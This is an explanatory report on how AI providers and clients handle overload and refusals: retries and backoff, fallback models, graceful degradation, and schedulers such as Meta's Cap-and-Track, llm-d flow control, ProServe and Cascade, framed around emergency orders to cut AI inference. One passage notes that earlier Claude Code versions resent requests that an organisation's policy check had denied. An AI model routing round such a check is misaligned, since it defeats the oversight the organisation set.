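Google Cloud advises customers on its Flex tier to wait longer for a response, for instance 30 minutes, and to avoid aggressive retries. It advises customers who submit batch jobs not to retry individual items, because the batch service does so itself. If a government ordered a provider to stop batch work, the provider would have to turn off its own retries as well as refuse new jobs.

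Unlike most clients, an AI agent usually needs the answer to one request before it can send the next. Suppose an agent normally sends a request every 10 seconds. If a request is refused and the agent retries ten times, with waits that double from 1 second up to a maximum of 60 seconds, it makes 11 attempts in about five minutes instead of the usual 30 requests. An agent that backs off can therefore reduce its load on the system even while it retries. This doesn't apply to a public website, where new users keep arriving while earlier requests are being retried.

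By default, one Claude Code session can also run up to 20 subagents in parallel, which are agents that each handle part of the task. If the provider refused a request from each subagent, together they could make 220 attempts. A gateway, a program that passes requests from many applications to AI providers, might add its own retries. If it made three attempts for each one it received, the provider could get 660 requests.

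People usually give up after a few failures, but unattended agents may not. Claude Code normally caps retries at 15, even if the user asks for more. A separate setting removes this cap for unattended sessions that need to wait through longer outages. Agents using it would resume work when service returned.

Claude Code can also distinguish between reasons for refusal. Even with the setting for unattended sessions turned on, recent versions stop retrying if an overload or rate-limit error carries a "do not retry" marker, much like Google's internal answer. If an organisation's own policy check denies a request, Claude Code does not resend it to the same model or another one, because the objection is to its content. Earlier versions sometimes resent such requests. This distinction could be useful for an order to cut AI inference, since a refusal that looked like ordinary overload would prompt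 the client to retry or go elsewhere.

### How a refusal at one provider becomes load at another

After a refusal, some clients switch to a different model. Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model and advises users of an overloaded model to choose another. Claude Code switches automatically if the user has named a fallback model. Classmethod's *I investigated the fallback model settings (fallbackModel) in Claude Code* confirms that overload triggers the switch. A smaller fallback model needs less computing per request, but its servers receive traffic that their operators may not have planned for.

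Other applications switch providers, though usually not by default. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that an application built for one company's models needs switching rules that its developers have set up in advance. Developers have increasing reason to do this, as IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that days of severe disruption across a group of AI and cloud services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

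Suppose provider A refuses 300 units of bulk work under a government order, and half of it switches automatically to provider B. B has a capacity of 600 units and already serves 500. Its demand rises to 650, so it must refuse 50. If it refuses at random, its own customers lose about 38 units, although the order did not apply to them. Some of the requests that B refuses may then return to A, which must do a little more work to refuse each one again.

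Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* warns that uncontrolled retries and automatic switching between providers can overload the remaining providers. The warning followed a 93-minute period on 3 September 2026 when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. But no provider linked the incidents, and the company behind Grok blamed an outage at its own computing centre in Memphis.

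There is little direct evidence that refusals at one provider have overloaded another. TensorFeed, which logged AI outages for a month, reports two occasions when a failure at one provider seemed to slow others within the hour. Mathrubhumi, covering an outage of both ChatGPT and Claude, found no verified evidence that traffic from Claude had caused ChatGPT's problems. Demand can move quickly, though. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* reports that Claude failed for several hours in March 2026 during a surge of new users, many of whom had left ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the US military. Those users moved by choice over several days, but automatic switching could move traffic within seconds.

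If the order in the example had covered both providers, B could have refused the 150 units of bulk work and kept serving all its own essential and interactive customers. But B would first have had to recognise that work as bulk, and the customer or gateway that sends a request also chooses its tier.

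## Serving cheaper answers instead of refusing

Graceful degradation lets an overloaded service answer more requests by doing less work on each. A client that gets a usable answer, even a poorer one, has less reason to retry or take its request to another provider than a client that is refused. Graceful degradation needs a trigger, a less demanding way to answer, and a rule for returning to normal.

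Google gives two examples of answers that take less work to produce. A search service can search only a small part of its index, and a service that normally reads from a central store can answer from a local copy that may be out of date. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* gives the example of a shop that leaves optional elements, such as personal recommendations, off its front page and shows everything else.

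A server can easily return to full answers too early. Suppose a full answer takes 10 milliseconds of server time and a simplified one takes 5, so the server can give 100 full answers or 200 simplified ones a second. When 120 requests arrive each second, it switches to simplified answers and is then only 60% busy. If it went back to full answers whenever it had spare capacity, it would be overloaded again at once, so the rule for switching back has to estimate whether the server could handle the current traffic with full answers. Google warns that complex degradation schemes can enter feedback cycles, and advises engineers to build in a quick way to turn them off.

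Cheaper answers also have a limit. If 250 requests arrive each second, the server in the example must still refuse 50.

### Brownout control

A service can give some users full answers and others answers that take less computation. In *Brownout* (2014), Klein, Maggio and colleagues proposed a controller that continuously adjusts the share of requests that receive optional content. The name comes from electricity grids, whose operators sometimes lower the voltage so that lights dim instead of going out.

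The controller sets a number between 0 and 1, the dimmer. At 0.3, each request has a 30% chance of getting the optional content. The controller updates the dimmer at regular intervals, every second in the main tests:

new dimmer = old dimmer + ((1 − *p*) / *α*) × (target latency − measured latency)

Here *α* is an estimate of how strongly the dimmer affects latency. In the tests, it was the latest measured latency divided by the dimmer setting that produced it. The constant *p* is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the controller more cautious.

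If the target is 1 second, the dimmer is at 0.5 and latency is 1.4 seconds, then *α* is 2.8. The dimmer drops to about 0.43 with *p* = 0.5, and to about 0.49 with *p* = 0.9. A higher *p* makes the controller react more slowly but tolerate worse estimates of the dimmer's effect. With *p* = 0.9, the true effect can be almost 20 times the estimate before the controller becomes unstable, compared with about twice the estimate when *p* = 0.1.

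Klein and colleagues tested the method on a demonstration auction site, to which they added product recommendations. With a constant number of simulated users, the site needed 4 processor cores to show everyone recommendations and 0.2 cores to show none. With the controller, it could run on 0.4 cores.

Those figures imply that a page with recommendations took about 20 times as much work as one without. If so, giving recommendations to half the visitors instead of all of them would multiply capacity by only 1.9, and giving them to a tenth would multiply it by nearly 7. Most of the gain would come from removing recommendations for that last tenth.

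In another test, the available processing power varied between four cores and half a core. A version that always showed recommendations to half its visitors had latency of up to 10 seconds and took a minute to recover after capacity returned. With the controller at *p* = 0.5, latency was mostly under 2 seconds and returned to that level less than 20 seconds after each cut in capacity.

The group also estimated revenue, counting a page as 1 unit and a recommendation as another 0.5. Over ten patterns of changing capacity, the controller with *p* = 0.8 earned more than showing recommendations on any fixed share of pages. The ranking depends partly on the assumed value of a recommendation, and all the tests ran on a single machine. In a test with a bulletin-board application, latency stayed above its target for a while even with the dimmer near zero.

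A dimmer can also respond to measurements other than latency, which would matter if a government ordered a cut while servers had spare capacity. Xu, Dastjerdi and Buyya (2016), in *Energy Efficient Scheduling of Cloud Application Components with Brownout*, used a dimmer to save energy in data centres and reported savings of more than 20%.

### Ways to make an AI answer cheaper

An AI provider can switch to a smaller model, or keep the same model and give it less to do. The table uses OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices are only a rough guide to computing work, since they also reflect what customers will pay.

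| Change | Saving at list prices | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (GPT-6.2 Sol) | 75% per token | More failures on hard tasks |
| Less reasoning before the answer | 4 cents per 1,000 tokens not generated | Mistakes on problems with many steps |
| Shorter answer | 4 cents per 1,000 tokens not generated | Missing detail |
| Shorter context (less earlier text for the model to read) | 0.8 cents per 1,000 tokens, or 0.04 cents if cached | Forgotten instructions and decisions |
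| No web search | 1 cent per search, plus the text it retrieves | Out-of-date answers |
| Slower processing | 30% if the answer may take up to 2 hours, 40% if up to 8 hours, 50% for batch work | Answers too late for anyone waiting |

Slower processing suits bulk work best, because the same model still does the whole job. But it only postpones the work, so it would help less in an emergency that lasted for days.

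A smaller model loses more quality on some tasks than on others. *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work. Opus scored 45.5% to Fable's 49.1% on one coding test, but 21.3% to Fable's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work.

Serving an older model may not save anything. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, costs $50, and Anthropic made the same price cut between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A proposed legal duty to consider falling back to earlier versions would therefore not necessarily reduce the load.

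Switching models in the middle of a conversation can add work at first, because providers cache the processed conversation and a different model can't use that cache. AWS notes that customers who move a conversation to another model normally pay again to cache it. In a 100,000-token conversation with 1,000-token answers, the next answer costs about 8 cents at OpenAI's prices if the customer stays with GPT-6.2 Astra and 26 cents after a switch to Sol. Later answers from Sol cost about 2 cents each, so the customer breaks even only after three more. During a short surge, a provider would do better to switch new conversations and keep long ones on their current model.

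Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that illustrate the other risks. Anthropic made them to reduce delays and wordiness, not to survive an overload.

- **Less reasoning.** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and explained the change in a message inside the program. Its tests had found slightly poorer results and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.
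- **Shorter context.** Claude Code was supposed to drop old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so at every later turn, which left the model forgetful and repetitive. The shortened requests also no longer matched the cache, and Anthropic believes this used up customers' limits faster. A change meant to save work had increased it.
- **Shorter answers.** An instruction asked the model to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing found no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

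### What AI services have told their users

The clearest public examples of automatic switching involve usage limits, which curb demand before an overload begins. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, subscribers to two ChatGPT plans could send 160 messages every three hours, after which a "mini" version would answer. Limits for free users could vary with "system conditions". A more recent OpenAI page says only that ChatGPT may continue with another available model after a user reaches a limit on reasoning.

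Some users say they were switched to a smaller model without notice. In *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reports that the screen showed GPT-5.6 while the data sent to the browser listed a mini model. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a respondent attributes such restrictions to account activity and declines to give details. Neither thread shows that load was the cause.

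Other services have openly turned people away. In June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, showed users a message that their chosen model was at capacity, in an incident that lasted about three hours (IsDown (2026), *Codex "Selected Model is at Capacity" Error*). The Chinese model Kimi K3 stopped accepting new subscriptions in July (ABC News (2026), *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity*), and OpenAI paused sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT plan in September (Osmonbekov (2026), *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Closing sign-ups protects quality for existing customers by turning away new ones.

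### Cheaper paths that fail when needed

Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* why the company almost never uses fallbacks, by which he means different mechanisms for achieving the same result. Fallbacks run so rarely that their faults can stay hidden for years, and the conditions that trigger them are hard to reproduce in a test.

His main example dates from around 2001. Amazon's website showed shipping speeds from a cache on each web server, and if a cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at about the same time, and the direct queries locked up the database. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

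That fallback put more load on the database than the normal path did, whereas graceful degradation is meant to reduce load. Leaving out an optional element also needs no second mechanism. Gabrielson's objection therefore applies more strongly to switching models than to dropping a web search. A smaller model may work well for its usual customers but fail with a program whose developers never tested that model.

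During the ChatGPT overload of February 2026, OpenAI's engineers moved capacity between service tiers as an emergency measure, but some of it had an incompatible configuration. This caused a few additional errors, including for users of a cheaper plan that the original fault had not affected.

The usual way to test the cheaper path is to run it routinely. Google suggests regularly keeping a few servers near overload so that they use it. Gabrielson recommends running both paths continuously in production if a fallback is essential. An AI provider could send a small share of consenting customers' requests to the smaller model every day, which would also let those customers find out what breaks. These drills would not reproduce the load of a real emergency, when all the traffic moves at once.

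### Poorer answers that look normal

When a system refuses a doctor's request, the doctor knows to look elsewhere. If the system switches to a weaker model without any notice, the doctor may rely on the answer as usual. Whether a refusal is safer depends on what other help is available. A hospital with an interpreter on call might prefer a refusal to a poor translation, while an ambulance crew with nobody to ask might prefer the poor translation.

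Quality loss is hard even for the provider to notice. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. A single doctor would be much less likely to notice.

Anthropic has also apologised for hidden degradation. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 altered its answers without notice for users suspected of using them to train a competing model. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic then switched to a visible fallback to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic was responding to suspected misuse rather than load, but an overloaded provider could notify users in the same way.

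Developers can already get some of this information. According to Anthropic's billing guide, its automatic fallback marks the response so the caller can tell what happened. OpenAI's responses include the service tier that handled the request, but the Standard label alone doesn't show whether the customer had asked for a better tier. A useful notice would give both the model requested and the model that answered, and the developer's program would have to show it to the doctor.

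Callers could also choose in advance between a weaker answer and a refusal. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic describes such an arrangement for requests that its safety filters block. The response shows that the model declined, and the developer can set up a retry on another model. For overload, a hospital could specify that diagnosis requests be refused if the full model is unavailable, but that a smaller model may handle appointment letters.

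### Weaker models that take more steps

A cheaper model saves less if it needs more steps to finish a task. Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 steps with GPT-6.2 Astra, and each step uses the same number of tokens on either model. Sol is a quarter of the price, so it would save 75% if it also took 20 steps. If it needs 60 steps, the saving falls to 25%, and at 80 steps it disappears. With more steps, the agent also makes more requests and runs for longer, and a person may have to redo the work if it fails.

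Switching to a cheaper model does save money on some tasks. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on the coding test CursorBench at half the cost per task, as quoted in eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. A provider can find out whether a switch saves computing by measuring the computing used per finished task instead of per request. It would need to do this before an emergency and separately for different kinds of work, because a switch that saves half the computing on short coding tasks could save nothing on an agent's week-long project.

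## Admission control for AI inference

Giving answers that take less compute lets an AI provider serve more requests, but if demand keeps rising, the provider still has to queue or refuse some. Engineers designed most of the controllers described so far for requests that finish in a fraction of a second. A request to an AI model can run for minutes, shares a chip with many others, takes up memory until it ends, and produces an answer whose length is unknown at the start.

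### How an inference engine uses its capacity

An inference engine is the program that runs a model on one or more AI chips. For each request, it first processes the prompt, many tokens in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). It stores intermediate results in the KV (key-value) cache for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again at each step. The cache grows until the request ends. *Cascade* (Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing speed limits prefill, while the speed of reading memory limits decode.

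An inference engine has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, so decoding one request at a time would leave most of the chip's computing power idle. Engines therefore run many requests as a batch and produce one token for each per step. New requests can join at any step, and finished ones leave. A long prompt would hold up the rest of the batch, so engines usually split it into chunks and process one chunk per step. Every request in the batch still has to wait for the whole step to finish, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Greedy Chunking* (2026). Larger chunks get through long prompts sooner but slow down the answers to other requests.

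Larger batches raise throughput only up to a point. Novotny, Szeto and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-AND-TRACK*, measured this at Meta with a small model on a single chip. On requests resembling Meta's post classification, the engine reached 95% of its maximum throughput with 8 requests at a time. On longer answers, it came within 3% of the maximum with 32. When the engineers admitted two or four times as many, throughput rose by at most 2.4%, and each request took two to four times as long.

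The work per request varies widely. Adnan and colleagues used two hours of traffic from Alibaba's cloud service for its Qwen models, in which the median answer was 39 tokens for automated requests from other software and 1,665 for reasoning tasks, and 1% of reasoning answers exceeded 34,000. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, timed 18 requests to a commercial model and found that an answer took about 3.3 seconds plus 0.0187 seconds per token. At that speed, a 39-token answer takes 4 seconds and a 34,000-token answer more than 10 minutes.

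### Why stopping a request midway wastes work

Preemption means stopping a running request to make room for another. An engine may also have to stop a request when the KV caches of its running requests outgrow the chip's memory. If it drops a request after generating 1,500 tokens of a 2,000-token answer, it loses all that work and has to start again if the client retries. Many applications show the answer as the model generates it, so the user would see the text break off. Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* says the gateway does not retry such responses.

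An engine that only pauses the request can save more. It can copy the KV cache to the computer's main memory and load it back later, or it can discard the cache and rebuild it from the prompt and the 1,500 tokens already generated. Rebuilding is faster than generating the tokens again because the engine can process existing text in parallel.

Both methods still take time that could have gone to other requests. Adnan and colleagues let waiting requests preempt running ones and found that 18% to 20% of all requests then had to restart, often recomputing more tokens than the preemption gained. They then let a request preempt others only if its expected work was at least as large as the work the others would lose, and capped preemptions at 20 in any 10 seconds.

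*PROSERVE* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler, built at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, that reduces the delays caused by pausing requests. The scheduler copies KV caches to ordinary memory while requests are still running, most often for low-priority requests because they are the most likely to be paused. The engine can then free the space at once when a more important request needs it. When a paused request resumes, the engine loads each layer's cache while computing the previous layer.

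Refusing a request before it starts avoids this waste. If a government ordered providers to stop bulk work, they could refuse new bulk requests and let the running ones finish. That would waste little, but the chips would take some minutes to become free.

### Meta's Cap-and-Track

Meta runs AI models on posts and live video to work out what they contain. Nobody waits for the results, but they become less useful with age. Cap-and-Track, which Novotny and colleagues published in November 2026, controls how fast these requests reach the models and handles more than 300 million of them on an ordinary day.

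The "cap" is a limit on each replica (one running copy of a model). In two of Meta's main workloads, the engine runs up to 128 requests at a time, while the server in front of it accepts 140 and immediately refuses any more. The 12 extra requests wait, for a few seconds at most, so that one can start as soon as a running request finishes. All other requests wait outside the engines in a durable queue, which survives crashes and releases the most important work first. A dispatcher takes requests from the queue and sends them to the engines. If an engine refuses a request, the dispatcher keeps it at the front of its own line and tries again.

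The engineers tested the cap by replaying requests to one replica at about twice the rate it could handle. Without the cap, goodput fell to zero after about four minutes and never recovered, although the engine processed as many tokens per second as before. Requests were waiting about three minutes, but callers gave up after 100 seconds. With the cap, the replica kept completing 8.6 requests a second. Dropping expired requests did not help, probably because requests that had waited almost 100 seconds still expired while the engine worked on them.

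The "track" part is the rule by which the dispatcher sets its sending rate. Every 15 seconds it works out what share of recent attempts the engines refused, and adjusts the rate:

| Share of attempts refused | Change to the sending rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | Raise by 3% |
| Over 2%, up to 50% | Multiply by 0.99 |
| Over 50%, up to 65% | Multiply by 0.85 |
| Over 65% | Multiply by 0.5 |

About three cuts of 1% undo one rise of 3%, so the rate stays close to the most that the engines will accept. In production, the engines typically refuse 4% to 8% of attempts when there is a backlog. The dispatcher needs no information about answer lengths in advance, because a run of long answers occupies slots for longer and so leads to more refusals.

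The rule adjusts slowly when capacity is lost. If 40% of the capacity disappears, the engines refuse about 40% of attempts, which triggers cuts of only 1% in the dispatcher's rate. Reaching 60% of the old rate takes 51 cuts, since 0.99^51 is about 0.6, and these take 13 minutes. By the same calculation, a loss of 80% would take about 15 minutes, because the larger cuts apply only until the engines refuse less than half of attempts. The delay does not overload the engines, because they refuse the excess immediately and the refused work stays in the queue.

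Several details of the rule correct early mistakes. The first versions also counted timeouts, so a burst of network delays slowed the dispatcher while the chips had spare capacity. They kept raising the rate on quiet nights, when the engines had too little work to refuse any, and then overloaded the engines when work returned. Now the dispatcher raises its rate only when it is sending at least 75% of what the rate allows. It also holds its rates steady while its own servers restart, because restarts cause misleading bursts of refusals. This safeguard was once so sensitive that it froze the rates for about 42 hours in one month.

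While capacity stays the same, a well-chosen fixed rate completes about as many requests as Cap-and-Track. In a replay on real chips that could handle about 108 requests a second, Cap-and-Track completed 108.5 a second and a rate fixed 20% above capacity completed 109.5. But the engines refused 15.5% of attempts at the fixed rate, compared with 3.8% under Cap-and-Track. When the engineers removed half the capacity for ten minutes, refusals rose to 58% at the fixed rate but fell under Cap-and-Track as the dispatcher slowed down.

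Meta also ran its old and new systems side by side on the same live traffic. To classify posts, the old system used 68 of Nvidia's H100 chips and the new one used 39, or 43% fewer, with equally good results. The old system sent work at a rate that engineers set by hand, and its engines accepted all of it. It began to produce errors at about two-thirds of the load the chips had handled in tests. Five of the 29 chips saved had been a safety margin.

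The smaller fleet made low-priority work wait longer at peaks. On the two busiest days of a large bulk job, the least important work waited a median of 6.6 hours, compared with half an hour under the old system. Meta now uses 45 chips so that backlogs clear faster.

In another comparison, each system had about 600 chips. The new system cleared each of the eight backlogs sooner, by a median of three hours. At full load, its engines ran a median of 124 requests at a time, compared with 41 for the old system's, but it completed only 9% more requests per chip. Most of that work was reading long prompts, which gains less from large batches than generating text does.

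Meta sets a freshness goal for each priority level of the post classifier. The table shows the share of items that met their goal, first over a month and then over the last three days of a four-day bulk job.

| Priority | Goal | Met over one month | Met during the bulk job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| High | 3 hours | 94% | 89% |
| Middle | 12 hours | 69% | 44% |
| Low | 24 hours | 83% | 55% |

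Most of the delay falls on the two lower levels because work doesn't gain priority as it waits. The lowest level does better than the middle one, probably because its goal is twice as long.

Another of Meta's bulk workloads uses a pool of capacity shared with an outside provider's other customers. On three consecutive mornings the pool lost most of its capacity, and Meta's completions there fell to 2% or 3% of their usual rate. The queue grew to between 8 and 11.5 hours' worth of work. When capacity returned each afternoon, the dispatcher sped up without human help and cleared the backlog in two to three hours, sometimes completing work at 12 times the usual rate. Three other workloads on the same dispatchers kept running at 98% or more of their normal rates. A provider without that much spare capacity would need much longer to catch up after an emergency.

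Cap-and-Track also has to work with limits other than the cap on each engine. For one model, Meta gives each caller a quota of tokens and counts them when an answer is complete, since its length is unknown before then. Because the count is accurate but late, the limiter lets through more than the quota allows and then refuses many requests at once. When traffic was near the limit, it refused a median of 14% of attempts, although the chips behind it still had idle time.

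Meta has not tried Cap-and-Track on chatbots or AI agents. A queue that can hold work for hours is of little use to a person waiting for a reply, so a service that handles both interactive requests and work that can wait also needs a way to prioritize requests.

### Priority bands in llm-d

llm-d is an open-source system that distributes requests among inference engines. Its "flow control" feature lets chat users and batch jobs share the same chips. It holds requests in a central queue and decides which to release next. Gateway API Inference Extension's *Flow Control Layer User Guide* explains the advantage of waiting centrally: once a request is in one engine's queue, it is stuck there even if another engine becomes free first. In August 2026 Red Hat announced that the feature was ready for general use in its AI Inference product, although the version in its OpenShift AI product is still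 a preview.

Flow control first measures how full the engines are. For each engine, it scores the length of the waiting queue and the use of KV cache memory, and keeps the higher score. The pool's saturation is the average of these scores across all engines. If one engine scores 0.5 for its queue and 0.9 for memory, and another scores 0.3 and 0.4, the saturation is the average of 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.65. Operators can instead measure saturation by counting the requests or tokens in progress.

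Each request carries a priority number like those in the earlier Red Hat example, and all requests with the same number form a band.

Every band has a usage ceiling. When saturation reaches a band's ceiling, requests in that band and all lower ones wait. Suppose the ceilings are 1 for premium traffic, 0.9 for standard and 0.6 for best-effort. At a saturation of 0.65, best-effort requests wait while the others go ahead. At 0.95, standard requests wait too, and at 1 everything waits. Among the bands that may proceed, the highest goes first.

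A work-conserving scheduler never leaves capacity idle while a request is waiting. Ceilings below 1 deliberately break that rule to keep room for important requests that arrive later. Lowering a band's ceiling keeps more capacity free. A ceiling near zero would hold back a band at almost any load, so an operator could use one to stop bulk work even when servers have spare capacity.

Within a band, flow control can release requests from each customer, or tenant, in turn. If tenant A has 1,000 requests waiting and tenants B and C have 10 each, the queue releases one from A, one from B, one from C, then repeats. All of B's and C's requests are released within the first 30, instead of waiting behind A's 1,000. Each turn releases one request regardless of how long it takes to run, so a tenant whose requests take ten times as long still gets far more than an equal share of the chips. Red Hat warns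 that the default setting ignores tenants and lets one starve the others.

A priority below 0 means the system may refuse a request when it is overloaded. The default is 0, so batch work is treated this way only if someone gives it a negative priority. Gateway API Inference Extension's *Priority and Capacity* describes an earlier rule under which a saturated system immediately refused every request below 0 and sent the rest to the engines' own queues. With flow control, requests below 0 can wait in the central queue too, up to a limit for their priority band.

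Requests at priority 0 or above can also fail. Flow control drops any request that waits too long or would push a queue past its configured limit. llm-d now sets these limits to 60 seconds and 5,000 requests per band by default. A batch request that waits behind chat traffic for more than a minute therefore fails, and the client has to retry it. To hold bulk work for hours, an operator would need something like Meta's durable queue in front of llm-d.

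When flow control refuses a request, it gives the client a reason. llm-d's *EPP HTTP Headers Reference* lists separate codes for requests that never reached an engine and requests that the system stopped after they had started. A client could use these codes to estimate how much work it had lost.

Red Hat benchmarked flow control on H100 chips with gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small open model. It tested whether low-priority traffic would absorb the delay when workloads shared chips, whether tenants in one band got fair treatment, how the admission settings changed latency, and whether reserving capacity protected important requests once they had started. Its published account is mostly qualitative:

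- With four classes of traffic under overload, requests in the top three usually received their first token in less than a second, while the batch class waited far longer.
- When one of three tenants in the same band sent a sudden burst, that tenant's own requests slowed down much more than the others'.
- A tight admission limit left more room for important requests but made the others start waiting sooner. A loose one could let in so much work that priority made little difference.

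The last result occurs because flow control only decides which requests start. A large batch request that entered an engine just before a surge of chat traffic still takes up memory and computing time there. To protect the chat users, the operator has to keep some capacity free in advance or preempt the batch request.

### ProServe and the value of an answer

To avoid the starvation that strict priority can cause, ProServe, the JD.com scheduler, gives each priority a weight and tries to earn the highest total score. Each token that arrives on time earns its request's weight, multiplied by a factor that can make the first token count for more than later ones. A token's deadline is:

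deadline of token *i* = target time to first token + (*i* − 1) × target time per token

With targets of 1 second for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later one, the 11th token is due 2 seconds after the request arrives. A late token has no value, but the tokens after it can still have full value if they meet their own deadlines. There is therefore little benefit in abandoning a request that has already missed one deadline.

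When the engine can meet all deadlines, ProServe serves the request with the nearest deadline first. When some requests might miss their deadlines, it ranks those by value per unit of computing time. Suppose a high-priority request has a weight of 2 and needs 40 milliseconds of work, and a low-priority one has a weight of 1 and needs 10. The low-priority request has twice the weight per millisecond, so it goes first. An operator can also set a waiting time after which any request moves to the front.

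Huang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic on real AI chips to compare ProServe with several other schedulers. ProServe scored up to 35% higher and met up to 52% more latency targets. A version of an existing scheduler with strict priority starved low-priority requests and scored worse overall. When important requests were given more weight, more of them met their targets and fewer of the others did, while the share of all requests that met their targets barely changed.

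ProServe was likely to do well on this score because the score is its own measure. The engineers also assigned high or low priority at random in the public datasets. A more realistic test used JD.com's own traffic and priorities on 32 copies of a model, and ProServe again did best. Even so, trading a few important requests for many unimportant ones is more suitable for a retailer than in an emergency. With a weight of 2, a trivial request can go ahead of an urgent medical one that takes more than twice as much work. An operator could prevent most such cases with a much larger weight, but that would be close to strict priority.

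### Cascade and the time a request can spare

Cascade, from the University of British Columbia, Microsoft and Nvidia, pays no attention to who sent a request or why. It estimates how long each request can still wait:

time to spare = target time to first token − estimated prefill time − time already waited

Under light load, Cascade first serves the request with the least time to spare. Under overload, this would favour long prompts, which take the most work. Adnan and colleagues give an example with a target of 9 seconds and a backlog of 10 long requests, which need 6 seconds each, and 60 short ones, which need 0.1 seconds each. The long requests have only 3 seconds to spare, so they would go first, and only one request would meet its target. As the backlog grows, Cascade adds a penalty of up to twice a request's prefill time to its time to spare, and serves the request with the lowest total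 first. With the full penalty, the long requests score 15 and the short ones 9.1, so all 60 short requests go first and finish within 6 seconds.

The engineers simulated Cascade on recorded traffic from live services. On average, its goodput was 10.4 times that of vLLM, a widely used engine that takes requests in order of arrival, and 1.8 times that of QoServe, a scheduler that also considers deadlines. The comparison with QoServe is more informative because vLLM's results collapsed on a few workloads, which inflates the 10.4 average. The simulator's prefill times were within about 5% of measurements on real chips, but its decode times were off by 9% to 19%.

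Cascade also treated long and short prompts more equally than QoServe, which met more targets on some workloads by putting long prompts last. Cascade never drops a request that has missed its target, but serves it after those that can still meet theirs. In one test with a 70-billion-parameter model, half of the requests received their first token within about half a second, while one in ten waited roughly an hour or more. Few clients would wait that long, so for interactive traffic, refusing such requests early would be better for clients and would avoid wasted computation.

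### Refusing the most expensive requests first

Yuan and colleagues at Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, studied a customer that sends requests to another company's model and can't see inside it. The customer's software estimates how long each answer will be and decides when to send the request. As delays grow, it first postpones requests for long answers, then refuses requests for very long ones, and finally refuses requests for long ones too. It never refuses requests for short answers.

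The paper compared this cost-based rule with three others on a simulated provider. The gentle rule treated all requests except short ones alike and only postponed them. The harsh rule also treated them alike but refused many more. The reversed rule was harder on long answers than on very long ones. The table shows the number of requests per second that met their deadlines and, in brackets, the number the customer refused per run.

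| Rule | Mixed lengths | Mostly long answers |
|---|---|---|
| By cost | 4.3 (5 refused) | 1.7 (14 refused) |
| Gentle for all | 1.4 (0 refused) | 0.8 (0 refused) |
| Harsh for all | 3.9 (17 refused) | 2.0 (29 refused) |
| Reversed | 1.4 (10 refused) | 0.8 (11 refused) |

The cost-based rule clearly beat the gentle rule on this measure. But with mixed answer lengths, the gentle rule refused no requests and all of them met their deadlines. The run took longer, probably because it included the very long answers that the cost-based rule had refused. When most answers were long, the gentle rule left 12% of requests unfinished. The harsh rule did slightly better than the cost-based rule in that case but refused twice as many requests. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the differences between the cost-based and harsh rules are well within the variation between runs.

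The method depends on predicting the length of an answer. Novotny and colleagues consider even specially trained predictors poor at this, but in Yuan and colleagues' simulation, errors of up to 60% made little difference to how many requests met their deadlines when lengths were mixed. With no information about length, the slowest 5% of short requests in the simulation took more than 2 seconds, compared with about 0.36 seconds with rough estimates.

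Alternating between short and long requests delays the long ones less than always serving short ones first. In a separate simulation by Yuan and colleagues, alternating cut the 90th-percentile latency of short requests by 32% and raised that of long ones by 17%, compared with serving requests in order of arrival. Always serving short requests first cut their latency by 27% and more than doubled the latency of long ones.

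A rule that refuses the requests needing the most compute first doesn't rely on labels from callers, so they can't cheat it by claiming to be important, though they could split one long request into several short ones. It would also refuse many reasoning tasks and other requests with long answers, which may include much of what a government wanted to stop. But compute use is a poor guide to harm. The rule would refuse a hospital's request for a detailed summary of a patient's history before it refused a spammer's requests for one-line messages, which would all go through.

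## What an emergency order could require of AI providers

An operator of llm-d can hold back bulk requests while serving all others, even when its chips have spare capacity. A government would need legal power to order AI providers to do this in an emergency. Lawmakers in Washington, London and California proposed several emergency powers over AI in 2026, often under the name "kill switch". Most would let a government shut down a model. A bill in the US Congress would also allow partial measures, but it doesn't specify whose requests a provider should keep serving.

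### The AI Kill Switch Act

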